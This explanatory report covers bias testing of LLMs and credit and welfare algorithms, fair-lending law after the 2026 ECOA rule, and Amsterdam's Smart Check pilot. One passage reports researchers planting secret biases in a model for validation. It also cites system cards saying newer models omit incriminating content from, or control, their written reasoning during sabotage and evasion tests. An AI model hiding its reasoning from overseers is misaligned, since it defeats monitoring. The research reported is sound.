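The hidden effects of sex all favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity all favoured minorities, including in university admissions. A man who loses an interview because of his sex has also suffered discrimination, but testing only for harm to women and minorities would have missed all these effects.

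The reasons a model gives for a decision can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on one loan application when researchers changed a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one response it treated the applicant's debts as too high to overcome, and in the other it said that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither response cited religion. Across all the applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

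The method also found influences that a tester might not have thought to check for. The two Gemma models approved loans 3 to 5 points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English or wrote formally. A lender could hardly justify this, since neither trait helps much in predicting repayment. The preference could also disadvantage immigrants.

To validate the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants without saying so. The method found 85 per cent of these planted biases and always got their direction right. It is less reliable when a model discusses a characteristic without relying on it. Grok often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity and called it irrelevant, which could lead the method to treat the influence as openly stated. A dash in the table may therefore mean that the model cited the characteristic, that the method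 did not test it on that model, or that any effect was too small to detect, so it is not evidence of fairness.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found biases of this kind by testing characteristics they chose themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues, who reused their job applications, report that the earlier effects were larger, at 6 to 12 points. They think this is partly because the models in their own study reasoned step by step, which Karvonen and Marks had found reduces bias. In EQUITRIAGE, step-by-step reasoning increased bias in most models, so a technique that helped in hiring may not help in triage.

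### What the paired cases leave out

A name can suggest age, class, religion or where someone grew up, as well as sex or race, so a tester who swaps names cannot be sure which of these changed the decision. Swapping names within the same group is one way to find out. When Young and Matthews replaced one Black woman's name with another, or made similar swaps in other groups, Gemini changed 18.5 per cent of its ratings, compared with 11.7 per cent when they swapped both name and sex. However, they ran the new versions through a different online service from the originals, so differences between the services may explain many of the changes. With DeepSeek, which they ran on one service throughout, changing only the stated sex produced an imbalance between women and men, but swapping names within a group did not.

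Edited cases can also be unrealistic. Arcuschin and colleagues' software turned "Neil" into "Neila" and gave a man called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. A model may react to the oddity instead of the characteristic being tested. A woman's name on a man's CV may stand out if few women in that occupation have a similar career. The researchers argue that such oddities are unlikely to explain effects that recur across thousands of applications and several companies' models, but they accept that oddities could affect which group appears to be favoured.

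Like the model in the Bordeaux study, the EQUITRIAGE models were given only a written record of each patient. In practice, extra clinical information could reduce bias by leaving less room for a patient's sex to affect the rating, or increase it by adding new cues about the patient's background. There is therefore no good reason to assume, as Young and Matthews suggest, that bias in their test is a lower limit on bias in practice.

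None of these studies observed a hospital or bank using a model to make decisions. An organisation's own instructions, settings and data could change the results in either direction, so it needs to test the complete system it plans to use, and test it again when the supplier updates the model.

### Tests of the newest models

None of these studies tested the main models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026. Developers publish their own test results in system cards, but these offer little help to a hospital or lender. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three evaluations under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about short scenarios. The list does not include paired tests of loan,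 hiring or triage decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with seven points that the company considers most important about the model's safety, and none concerns discrimination.

A model with a good benchmark score still needs to be tested on the decision itself. *HALF* (2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets and found that strong performance on neutral benchmarks did not guarantee fairness in more realistic tasks.

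The system cards also give reasons for more caution about relying on a model's explanations. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. The companies were looking for sabotage and evasion, not discrimination, so these findings do not show that the new models hide bias against patients or borrowers. But a bank can better test whether an applicant's sex affects a loan decision by changing the sex listed on the application and comparing the results than by reading the model's reasons.

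## How are credit models tested, and what follows when a disparity is found?

Most credit models are not language models and never see an applicant's name or sex, so testers often cannot change those details to see whether the decision changes. Instead, they compare results for whole groups of applicants, which American lenders call fair-lending testing. The steps follow the definition of disparate impact that was for decades part of Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Under that definition, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, regardless of the lender's intent, unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well.

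A tester therefore works through four steps:

1. Compare approval rates, average scores and prices between groups.
2. Find the inputs that produce any gap.
3. Ask whether each of those inputs serves a legitimate business need.
4. Search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap.

### Measuring and explaining the gap

The lender in the earlier examples approves 78 per cent of group A and 54 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.69. (A US lender would usually have to infer race from names and addresses to calculate this ratio.) The approval rate depends on where the lender sets its threshold, so testers also compare average scores, which are 80 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B. To compare models that use different scales, they divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual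 scores are spread. The standard deviation here is about 28 points, so the averages are 0.7 standard deviations apart.

In a simple points-based model, the tester can work out what each input adds to the gap. If each year of credit history earns two points, and people in group A average five more years than the other group, credit history accounts for 10 points of the gap. Complex models have no fixed number of points per input, so testers remove or scramble one input at a time and see how the gap changes. This can mislead when inputs overlap. Removing credit history may barely change the gap if the applicant's age and number of accounts give the model much the same information.

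The third step needs judgement as well as statistics. Income directly affects whether someone can afford a loan. The default rate at an applicant's college, which the student lender Earnest used until 2017, measures how often other people defaulted, so using it is harder to justify even if it helps to predict repayment.

Testers also check whether an input is a close proxy for a protected characteristic, usually by trying to predict group membership from it. Checking inputs one by one can miss a proxy that a model forms by combining them. Suppose half of each group lives in the north of a town and half uses the local credit union, so neither fact alone helps predict anyone's group. If the credit union's customers in group B all live in the north and those in group A all live in the south, a model can predict everyone's group from the two facts together. A model with hundreds of inputs has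 far more combinations than anyone can check.

### What should a tester hold constant?

A raw gap between groups partly reflects differences in income and debt, which most people think a lender may consider. Testers can instead compare applicants with similar finances, but this can hide the unfairness they are looking for.

New York's inquiry into the Apple Card used the second kind of comparison. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card, which Goldman Sachs issued, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. The state's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, examined the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and interviewed people who had complained. It used regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

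In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published in March 2021, the Department said it found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit records generally got similar results. Spouses who shared their money could still have different credit histories, for example because one held the accounts and the other was only an authorised user. The Department criticised the bank's customer service and how it explained its decisions.

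This is good evidence that the model did not penalise women for being women, but weaker evidence that the credit records themselves are fair. If wives more often have thin records because the household's accounts are in their husbands' names, a test that compares people with similar records will not detect that disadvantage.

Earnest's use of college default rates shows how much the choice of controls can matter. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 70 per cent of Black applicants, but approves both groups at the same rate when their colleges have the same default rate. A tester who holds the college default rate constant will find no gap. That result would show that the gap comes from the college default rate, but not that the lender is justified in using it. A tester should therefore report the raw gap first, then add the controls one at a time and justify each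 one.

Earnest's settlement obliges the company to run fair-lending tests, put its AI models under written controls and report to the Massachusetts Attorney General.

### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Many different models can usually predict repayment about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. In their study of Australian personal loans, Coston and colleagues called such models "the set of good models". These models make roughly the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

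Suppose the lender replaces one input, the length of an applicant's credit history, with a record of rent payments. Both help to predict repayment, but more people in group B have a good record of paying rent than a long credit history. The results might be:

| | Existing model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved in A | 720 of 800 | 690 of 800 |
| Good borrowers approved in B | 480 of 600 | 510 of 600 |
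| Defaulters approved in A | 60 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Defaulters approved in B | 60 of 400 | 70 of 400 |
| Correct decisions | 1,680 of 2,000 | 1,680 of 2,000 |
| Profit, at £1,000 gained or £3,000 lost per loan | £840,000 | £840,000 |
| Approval rates in A and B | 78% and 54% | 74% and 58% |

The alternative is exactly as accurate and profitable as the existing model. It cuts the gap in approval rates from 24 points to 16, and the gap in true positive rates from 10 points to about 1. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model, and might never learn that the alternative existed.

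Under the alternative, however, 30 good borrowers in A lose loans that the existing model would have given them. The profits are equal, but whether this trade-off is fair is a separate, ethical question. The lender may be able to avoid the trade-off by adding the rent records and keeping the credit histories.

There may be no model that narrows the gap without performing worse. This is the case if the lender's model is already on the Pareto frontier, but the lender can find that out only by searching for alternatives.

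### How the search works

The simplest method is to drop or replace the inputs that contribute most to the gap, retrain the model, and measure accuracy and disparity again. This is easy to explain to a regulator, but testers can't try every combination of inputs. A model with 40 inputs has 780 possible pairs and more than a trillion combinations of all sizes.

Another method changes what the model is trained to do. Developers normally choose the model with the smallest prediction error. They can add a penalty for disparity:

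total loss = prediction error + λ × |average score in A − average score in B|

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ brings the groups' scores closer together but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Training at many values of λ produces a range of models for the lender to choose from. The developer needs to know or estimate applicants' groups during training, but the finished model does not use them to score anyone.

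Developers can also retrain a model hundreds of times with different settings, random starting points or samples of past borrowers. They discard the models that perform noticeably worse than the original and, of the rest, keep the one with the smallest disparity. Training does not have to take account of race, which developers consider only when they compare the finished models.

Searching through many models brings back the problem of testing until something passes. Suppose 200 retrained models all have a true gap of 24 points, and chance shifts each measured gap with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 200 will typically show a gap of about 21 points, but on new applicants its gap will return to about 24. A lender should therefore set aside some records before the search and use them only to test the chosen model. Even then, the gap may widen later if different people start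 to apply. Lenders also don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so a search based on existing borrowers may choose a model that works badly for the people it would newly approve.

Searching for a model with a smaller racial gap also creates a legal problem, because the search has to take race into account somewhere. The riskiest approach is to set a lower threshold for one group, which may be disparate treatment. A fairness penalty avoids using race in the decision itself, but it can have much the same effect as separate thresholds. Wilms and Heitz found that a model without the protected characteristic can still approximate them by using other inputs. Dropping an unjustified input, or choosing between finished models that apply one formula to every applicant, seems easier to defend. But a lender that picks a model because of its racial results may still face the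 objection that it acted because of race.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an American company whose AI model assesses loan applicants. The model's use of unusual inputs, such as education, worried two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. Under an agreement between Upstart and the two groups, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model from 2020 to 2024. The firm published its first report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in 2021.

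In November 2021 the monitor reported a gap in approval rates between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants that was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The gap was not adjusted for differences in creditworthiness. Relman Colfax therefore sensibly said that it did not by itself demonstrate a violation, but did oblige the monitor to look for less discriminatory models.

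The monitor found no evidence that any input acted as a close proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and no disparities in price. But when the second report appeared, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted that tests of individual inputs cannot rule out proxies that arise when a model combines them. A proxy check also cannot replace a comparison of results, because the approval gap existed even though the monitor found no evidence of close proxies.

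By September 2022 the monitor, Relman Colfax, had identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. Upstart had updated its model in the meantime, so Relman Colfax did not recommend adopting the alternative and advised Upstart to run the same search on its current model and later versions. If a search finishes after the developer has updated the model, it produces an alternative to a model that is no longer in use, so lenders need to build the search into development.

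Upstart and the monitor then disagreed about what counts as performing as well as the original model. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected the proposed alternative model, saying it would reduce accuracy by an unacceptable amount. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities. The monitor did not validate that claim, and the arrangement ended in an impasse.

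The monitor, Relman Colfax, argued that the comparison should allow for uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform on future borrowers. Suppose a lender estimates from tests that its existing model will earn £840,000, give or take £40,000, and that an alternative with a much smaller gap will earn £825,000. The £15,000 difference is well within the range of error, so the monitor's approach could treat the two as comparable, whereas a lender that insisted on an exact match would reject the alternative. The final report, quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, called the issue "critical" and questioned a rule that an alternative must exactly equal the original.

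Requiring an alternative to match the original model's performance exactly is too strict. The original was chosen partly because it did well on one set of data, and the alternative might have done better on a slightly different sample. But under the monitor's approach, a small test would have a wide margin of error, so a much worse model could count as comparable. In the example, if a smaller test had a margin of £150,000, an alternative expected to earn £700,000 would be accepted. To prevent this, the lender and its overseer should agree before the search on the largest loss they will accept and how much data they need to detect it. Upstart and its monitor were still arguing about the method after they had an alternative to consider.

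### Why the Bureau removed disparate impact from its rule

The duty under ECOA to look for a less discriminatory alternative depended on the law covering disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a rule that ECOA does not cover it, effective 21 July. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

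The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on the statute's wording to conclude that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the state of mind behind them, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a consequence. ECOA provides only that a creditor may not "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics.

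The older version of Regulation B, from 1977, relied on congressional committee reports. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The Bureau accepts that these reports support the old reading but holds that they cannot add what the statute leaves out.

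In the 2015 judgment, the Supreme Court also held that a separate section of the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. That section forbids firms to "discriminate against any person" because of race in mortgages and other property transactions. The holding is awkward for the Bureau because the section, like ECOA, doesn't mention consequences. The Bureau replies that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. It says ECOA's exemptions all concern conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination, such as asking about an applicant's age.

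The Bureau also argues on policy grounds that fear of liability can push lenders to balance their results by race, which raises constitutional doubts, and can deter them from trying new methods. It adds that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and users and so hinder the use of AI models to expand credit.

### The critics' reply

Opponents read "on the basis of" differently. They point out that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* and that Congress wrote ECOA only a few years later with that case in mind. They also argue that the section on punitive damages, under which courts must consider how far a violation was intentional, would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The Bureau answers that intent has degrees and that the section may distinguish deliberate from reckless conduct.

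History supports the critics. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, says it "strains credulity" that regulators and courts misread the statute for 50 years under both parties. Commenters noted that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. However, court rulings offer less support than the critics suggest. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have held that ECOA covers disparate impact, neither with much analysis of the text, and two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

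On the constitutional point, critics said that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing their results by race. Some argued that credit is not a contest for a fixed number of places, so helping one group need not hurt another. That is true when a lender finds better information about people it used to refuse, but some alternative models help one group at the expense of another, as in the example where 30 good borrowers in group A lose out.

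The critics' practical argument is strongest for AI. A model that learns from thousands of records has no motive, and its developer may have had none either. The Bureau says ECOA still forbids lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies to favour or disadvantage a group. That would cover a lender that chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but not one that gave postcodes to a model in good faith and never looked at the result. The Bureau does not really dispute this, and describes the loss of liability for such policies as Congress's choice.

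### What remains of the law

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that these claims rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute, not on the regulation. A Black applicant can therefore bring a federal disparate-impact claim if refused a mortgage by a model that disadvantages Black applicants without justification. If the same model refused them a car loan, they would first have to persuade a court that the Bureau has misread ECOA.

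For credit cards, car loans and student loans, state law now matters most. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Coverage elsewhere is uneven. State courts do not have to follow the Bureau's view of a federal law when they interpret state law.

Federal agencies have meanwhile stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending examinations. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August.

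Lenders still have reasons to test. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* says many will keep their programmes because claims can reach back five years, long enough for another administration to revive them. Consumer Reports' *Fairness and Nondiscrimination*, a set of standards for financial AI products, argues that a company that does not test cannot know whether it discriminates. It also warns that if a lender finds a proxy and keeps using it, its documented knowledge could strengthen a claim of intentional discrimination. That risk is a reason to fix the problem, though it might also lead a cautious lawyer to advise against testing.

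The Bureau could have reduced this risk. Several commenters who supported the rule asked it to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results. It declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved. In the same document, it describes lenders' analyses of their results by protected group as part of the constitutional problem. A lender that operates in Massachusetts may therefore need to measure racial gaps to comply with state law, without any federal assurance that it may act on what it finds.

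### The court challenges

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to set aside the revised ECOA rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI as a software developer. Both have a commercial interest in fair-lending testing. BLDS was also on the team that monitored Upstart, and Relman Colfax now represents the plaintiffs, so the people who made the fullest public case for less discriminatory alternatives are also involved in the dispute over whether the law requires them.

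The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the Bureau adopted it improperly. They did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend it while the case continues, so the new version has applied to lenders since July. Written arguments are due to finish on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau's reading of the statute.

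The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It also challenges the rule's narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and its limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Because the cases are in two federal circuits, the appeals courts could disagree, which would make a Supreme Court ruling more likely.

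## What happened when Amsterdam tested a welfare algorithm thoroughly?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it on past applications, corrected a bias it found, and then tried the algorithm on new applicants. Gaps between groups reappeared in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the project.

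### What Smart Check was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to a city policy adviser's figures, reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

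Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back, so catching a mistake early can spare them a debt.

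A flag did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that works out a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

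total = *f*₁(previous claims) + *f*₂(assets) + *f*₃(number of addresses) + …

The model converted the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the city flagged anyone above 0.56. Staff could see how much each detail had raised an applicant's score, but they had to compare flags with outcomes to learn whether the model wrongly flagged one group more often than others.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this term differently. If staff had judged people of foreign origin more harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

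### The welfare recipients' objection

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed it and, in March 2022, advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives the Council's reasons. It considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and objected to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find so few irregularities was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure matters because even a good model produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Among 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 80 per cent of them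 and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of everyone else would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 others. Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so its own ratio might have been better.

The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought the full Council would never have supported the idea. The Council's distrust was not unusual. Research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated decisions about them.

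### Which errors should be equal?

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the applicant, so all groups should bear that burden equally. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, the city decided against measuring the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

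The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the percentages below for this model, and the counts per 1,000 applicants follow from them.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deserved investigation | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, did not deserve it | 177 | 137 |
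| Not flagged, deserved investigation | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, did not deserve it | 226 | 393 |
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. As with COMPAS, both results can be true because the base rates differ. About 60 per cent of these non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones.

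The reversal depends on the experts' judgements, however. If they had been wrong about 35 of the 354 flags they upheld against non-Dutch applicants, the share of wrong flags would have been about 40 per cent in both groups.

The city's chosen measure also understated the problem. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among people who did not deserve investigation, the non-Dutch were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The figures differ because the city's measure divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who deserved investigation, who made up a larger share of the non-Dutch. If the city had cut wrong flags to 137 per 1,000 in both groups, the model would have passed, but it would still have flagged 34 per cent of non-Dutch applicants who did not deserve investigation, compared with 26 per cent of such Dutch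 applicants. The false positive rate would have been a better choice, although it also requires outcomes for unflagged applications.

### Reweighting the training data

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias.

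They used reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. For example, suppose the training data contained 1,000 people with a Western nationality, of whom 500 had deserved investigation, and 1,000 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 600 had. Developers could use these weights:

| | Deserved investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 500 cases × 1.10 = 550 | 500 cases × 0.90 = 450 |
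| Non-Western nationality | 600 cases × 0.92 = 550 | 400 cases × 1.13 = 450 |

After weighting, 55 per cent of each group counts as deserving investigation. The model then gains less from treating an input as a sign of risk merely because it is more common among people with a non-Western nationality. The weighting does not change anyone's record, and the model still does not need an applicant's nationality as an input.

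Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. With them, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, when tested on past applications. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

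But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap in the share of wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it started in April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

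Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that the model led to more investigations than before, and that those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if the model flagged more people and about the same share of its flags were correct, the number of wrong flags must have risen. The city may have meant that wrong flags made up a slightly smaller share of all flags.

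### Why did the gaps reverse?

More than half of the people in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applications. A model trained on data with so many suspect cases gives scores that are too high. If 7 per cent is roughly the true base rate, and the data were otherwise representative, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9 per cent chance that an application deserved investigation. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

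This probably explains why the model flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold. But it does not explain why the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants reversed. When few applicants deserve investigation, the share of a group wrongly flagged is close to its false positive rate. In the example where both groups had 137 wrong flags per 1,000, the false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants. Moving to a more typical mix of cases should therefore have led to a larger share of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants being wrongly flagged.

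The pool of applicants may have changed. The pilot began more than a year after the last application in the earlier test, and a detail that signalled an error in 2021 might have meant something else in 2023. This is plausible, but the published accounts do not show which characteristics changed.

The reweighting may also have seemed more successful than it was because it had been fitted to old records. Lighthouse Reports analysed results from the original training and test data, the later test on past applications, and the pilot. Only the pilot tested the reweighting on new applicants.

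Chance could account for much of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the men, about the same as the first model's figure for Dutch applicants. It would then have wrongly flagged 112 men and, at a rate 22 per cent higher, 137 women. That is a gap of 3.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.7, which includes zero. If the rate of wrong flags were much higher than assumed here, the same 22 per cent difference would be statistically significant. The journalists also compared several groups, which increases the risk of finding a difference by chance.

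The pilot is therefore good evidence that the city had not shown its model to be fair, but weaker evidence that the model was biased against women. De Koning similarly said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

The usefulness of those months would have depended on how large a gap between groups the city would accept. If 14 per cent of each group were wrongly flagged, the city would need about 4,600 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap was below three percentage points, and about 10,300 to show that it was below two. At the pace implied by Lighthouse Reports' dates, another year would have brought in about 6,400 applications.

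Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, although no test on a sample could have provided that certainty.

### What each stage caught

| Stage | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Participation Council's review | Use of age; doubts about whether the project was proportionate |
| Test on past applications | More wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants and men |
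| Comparison with caseworkers | Caseworkers' wrong flags fell more often on women and Dutch nationals |
| Live pilot | Too many investigations; more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals |
| Journalists' analysis | More wrong flags for parents |

The city's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children, so it missed that full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants. The gap already existed in the first model, and reweighting by nationality widened it.

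European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, returning only totals for each group. The journalists say in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, as far as they know, this was the first such arrangement. It made an outside audit possible, but they had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those it had published.

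### Were the caseworkers any fairer?

Few organisations measure the bias of the staff an algorithm would replace. Amsterdam did, and found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones. The first model had the opposite biases and was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers. After reweighting, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers.

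In the pilot, both the model and the caseworkers appeared to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants more often. One possible reason is that staff decided which flags were wrong, and they may have cleared these groups more readily. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first model was also measured against staff judgements and showed the opposite pattern. The city could have tested this by asking staff to judge some files without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality.

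The sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center describes a human review alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with nothing to compare the model with. Randomly assigning some applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model would have shown which did better on similar applicants.

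When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process it had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this difficult to accept, and the ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people. They are right that stopping the project did not remove the unfairness. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists safeguards such as having a second person check every decision and offering staff training on prejudice. These may help, but the city can't tell whether women are still wrongly flagged more often unless it measures this again. It promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

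### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam used a much cruder system from 2017 to 2021. It ranked existing welfare recipients using 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Each year the city investigated the recipients with the highest scores, 1,000 on average. The code could check whether some groups were flagged too often, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used this check. Rotterdam says it suspended the model after other internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

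The journalists later changed everyone's Dutch from good to poor in the records used to train the model, which made people more than twice as likely to be flagged. Age was the most important input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Amsterdam's checks on past applications could have revealed such problems before anyone was investigated, but Rotterdam had already selected thousands of people.

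### Could any test have justified Smart Check?

Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems that are free of bias. Even if that is true, caseworkers are not free of bias either, so it does not show whether a city should use algorithms or caseworkers.

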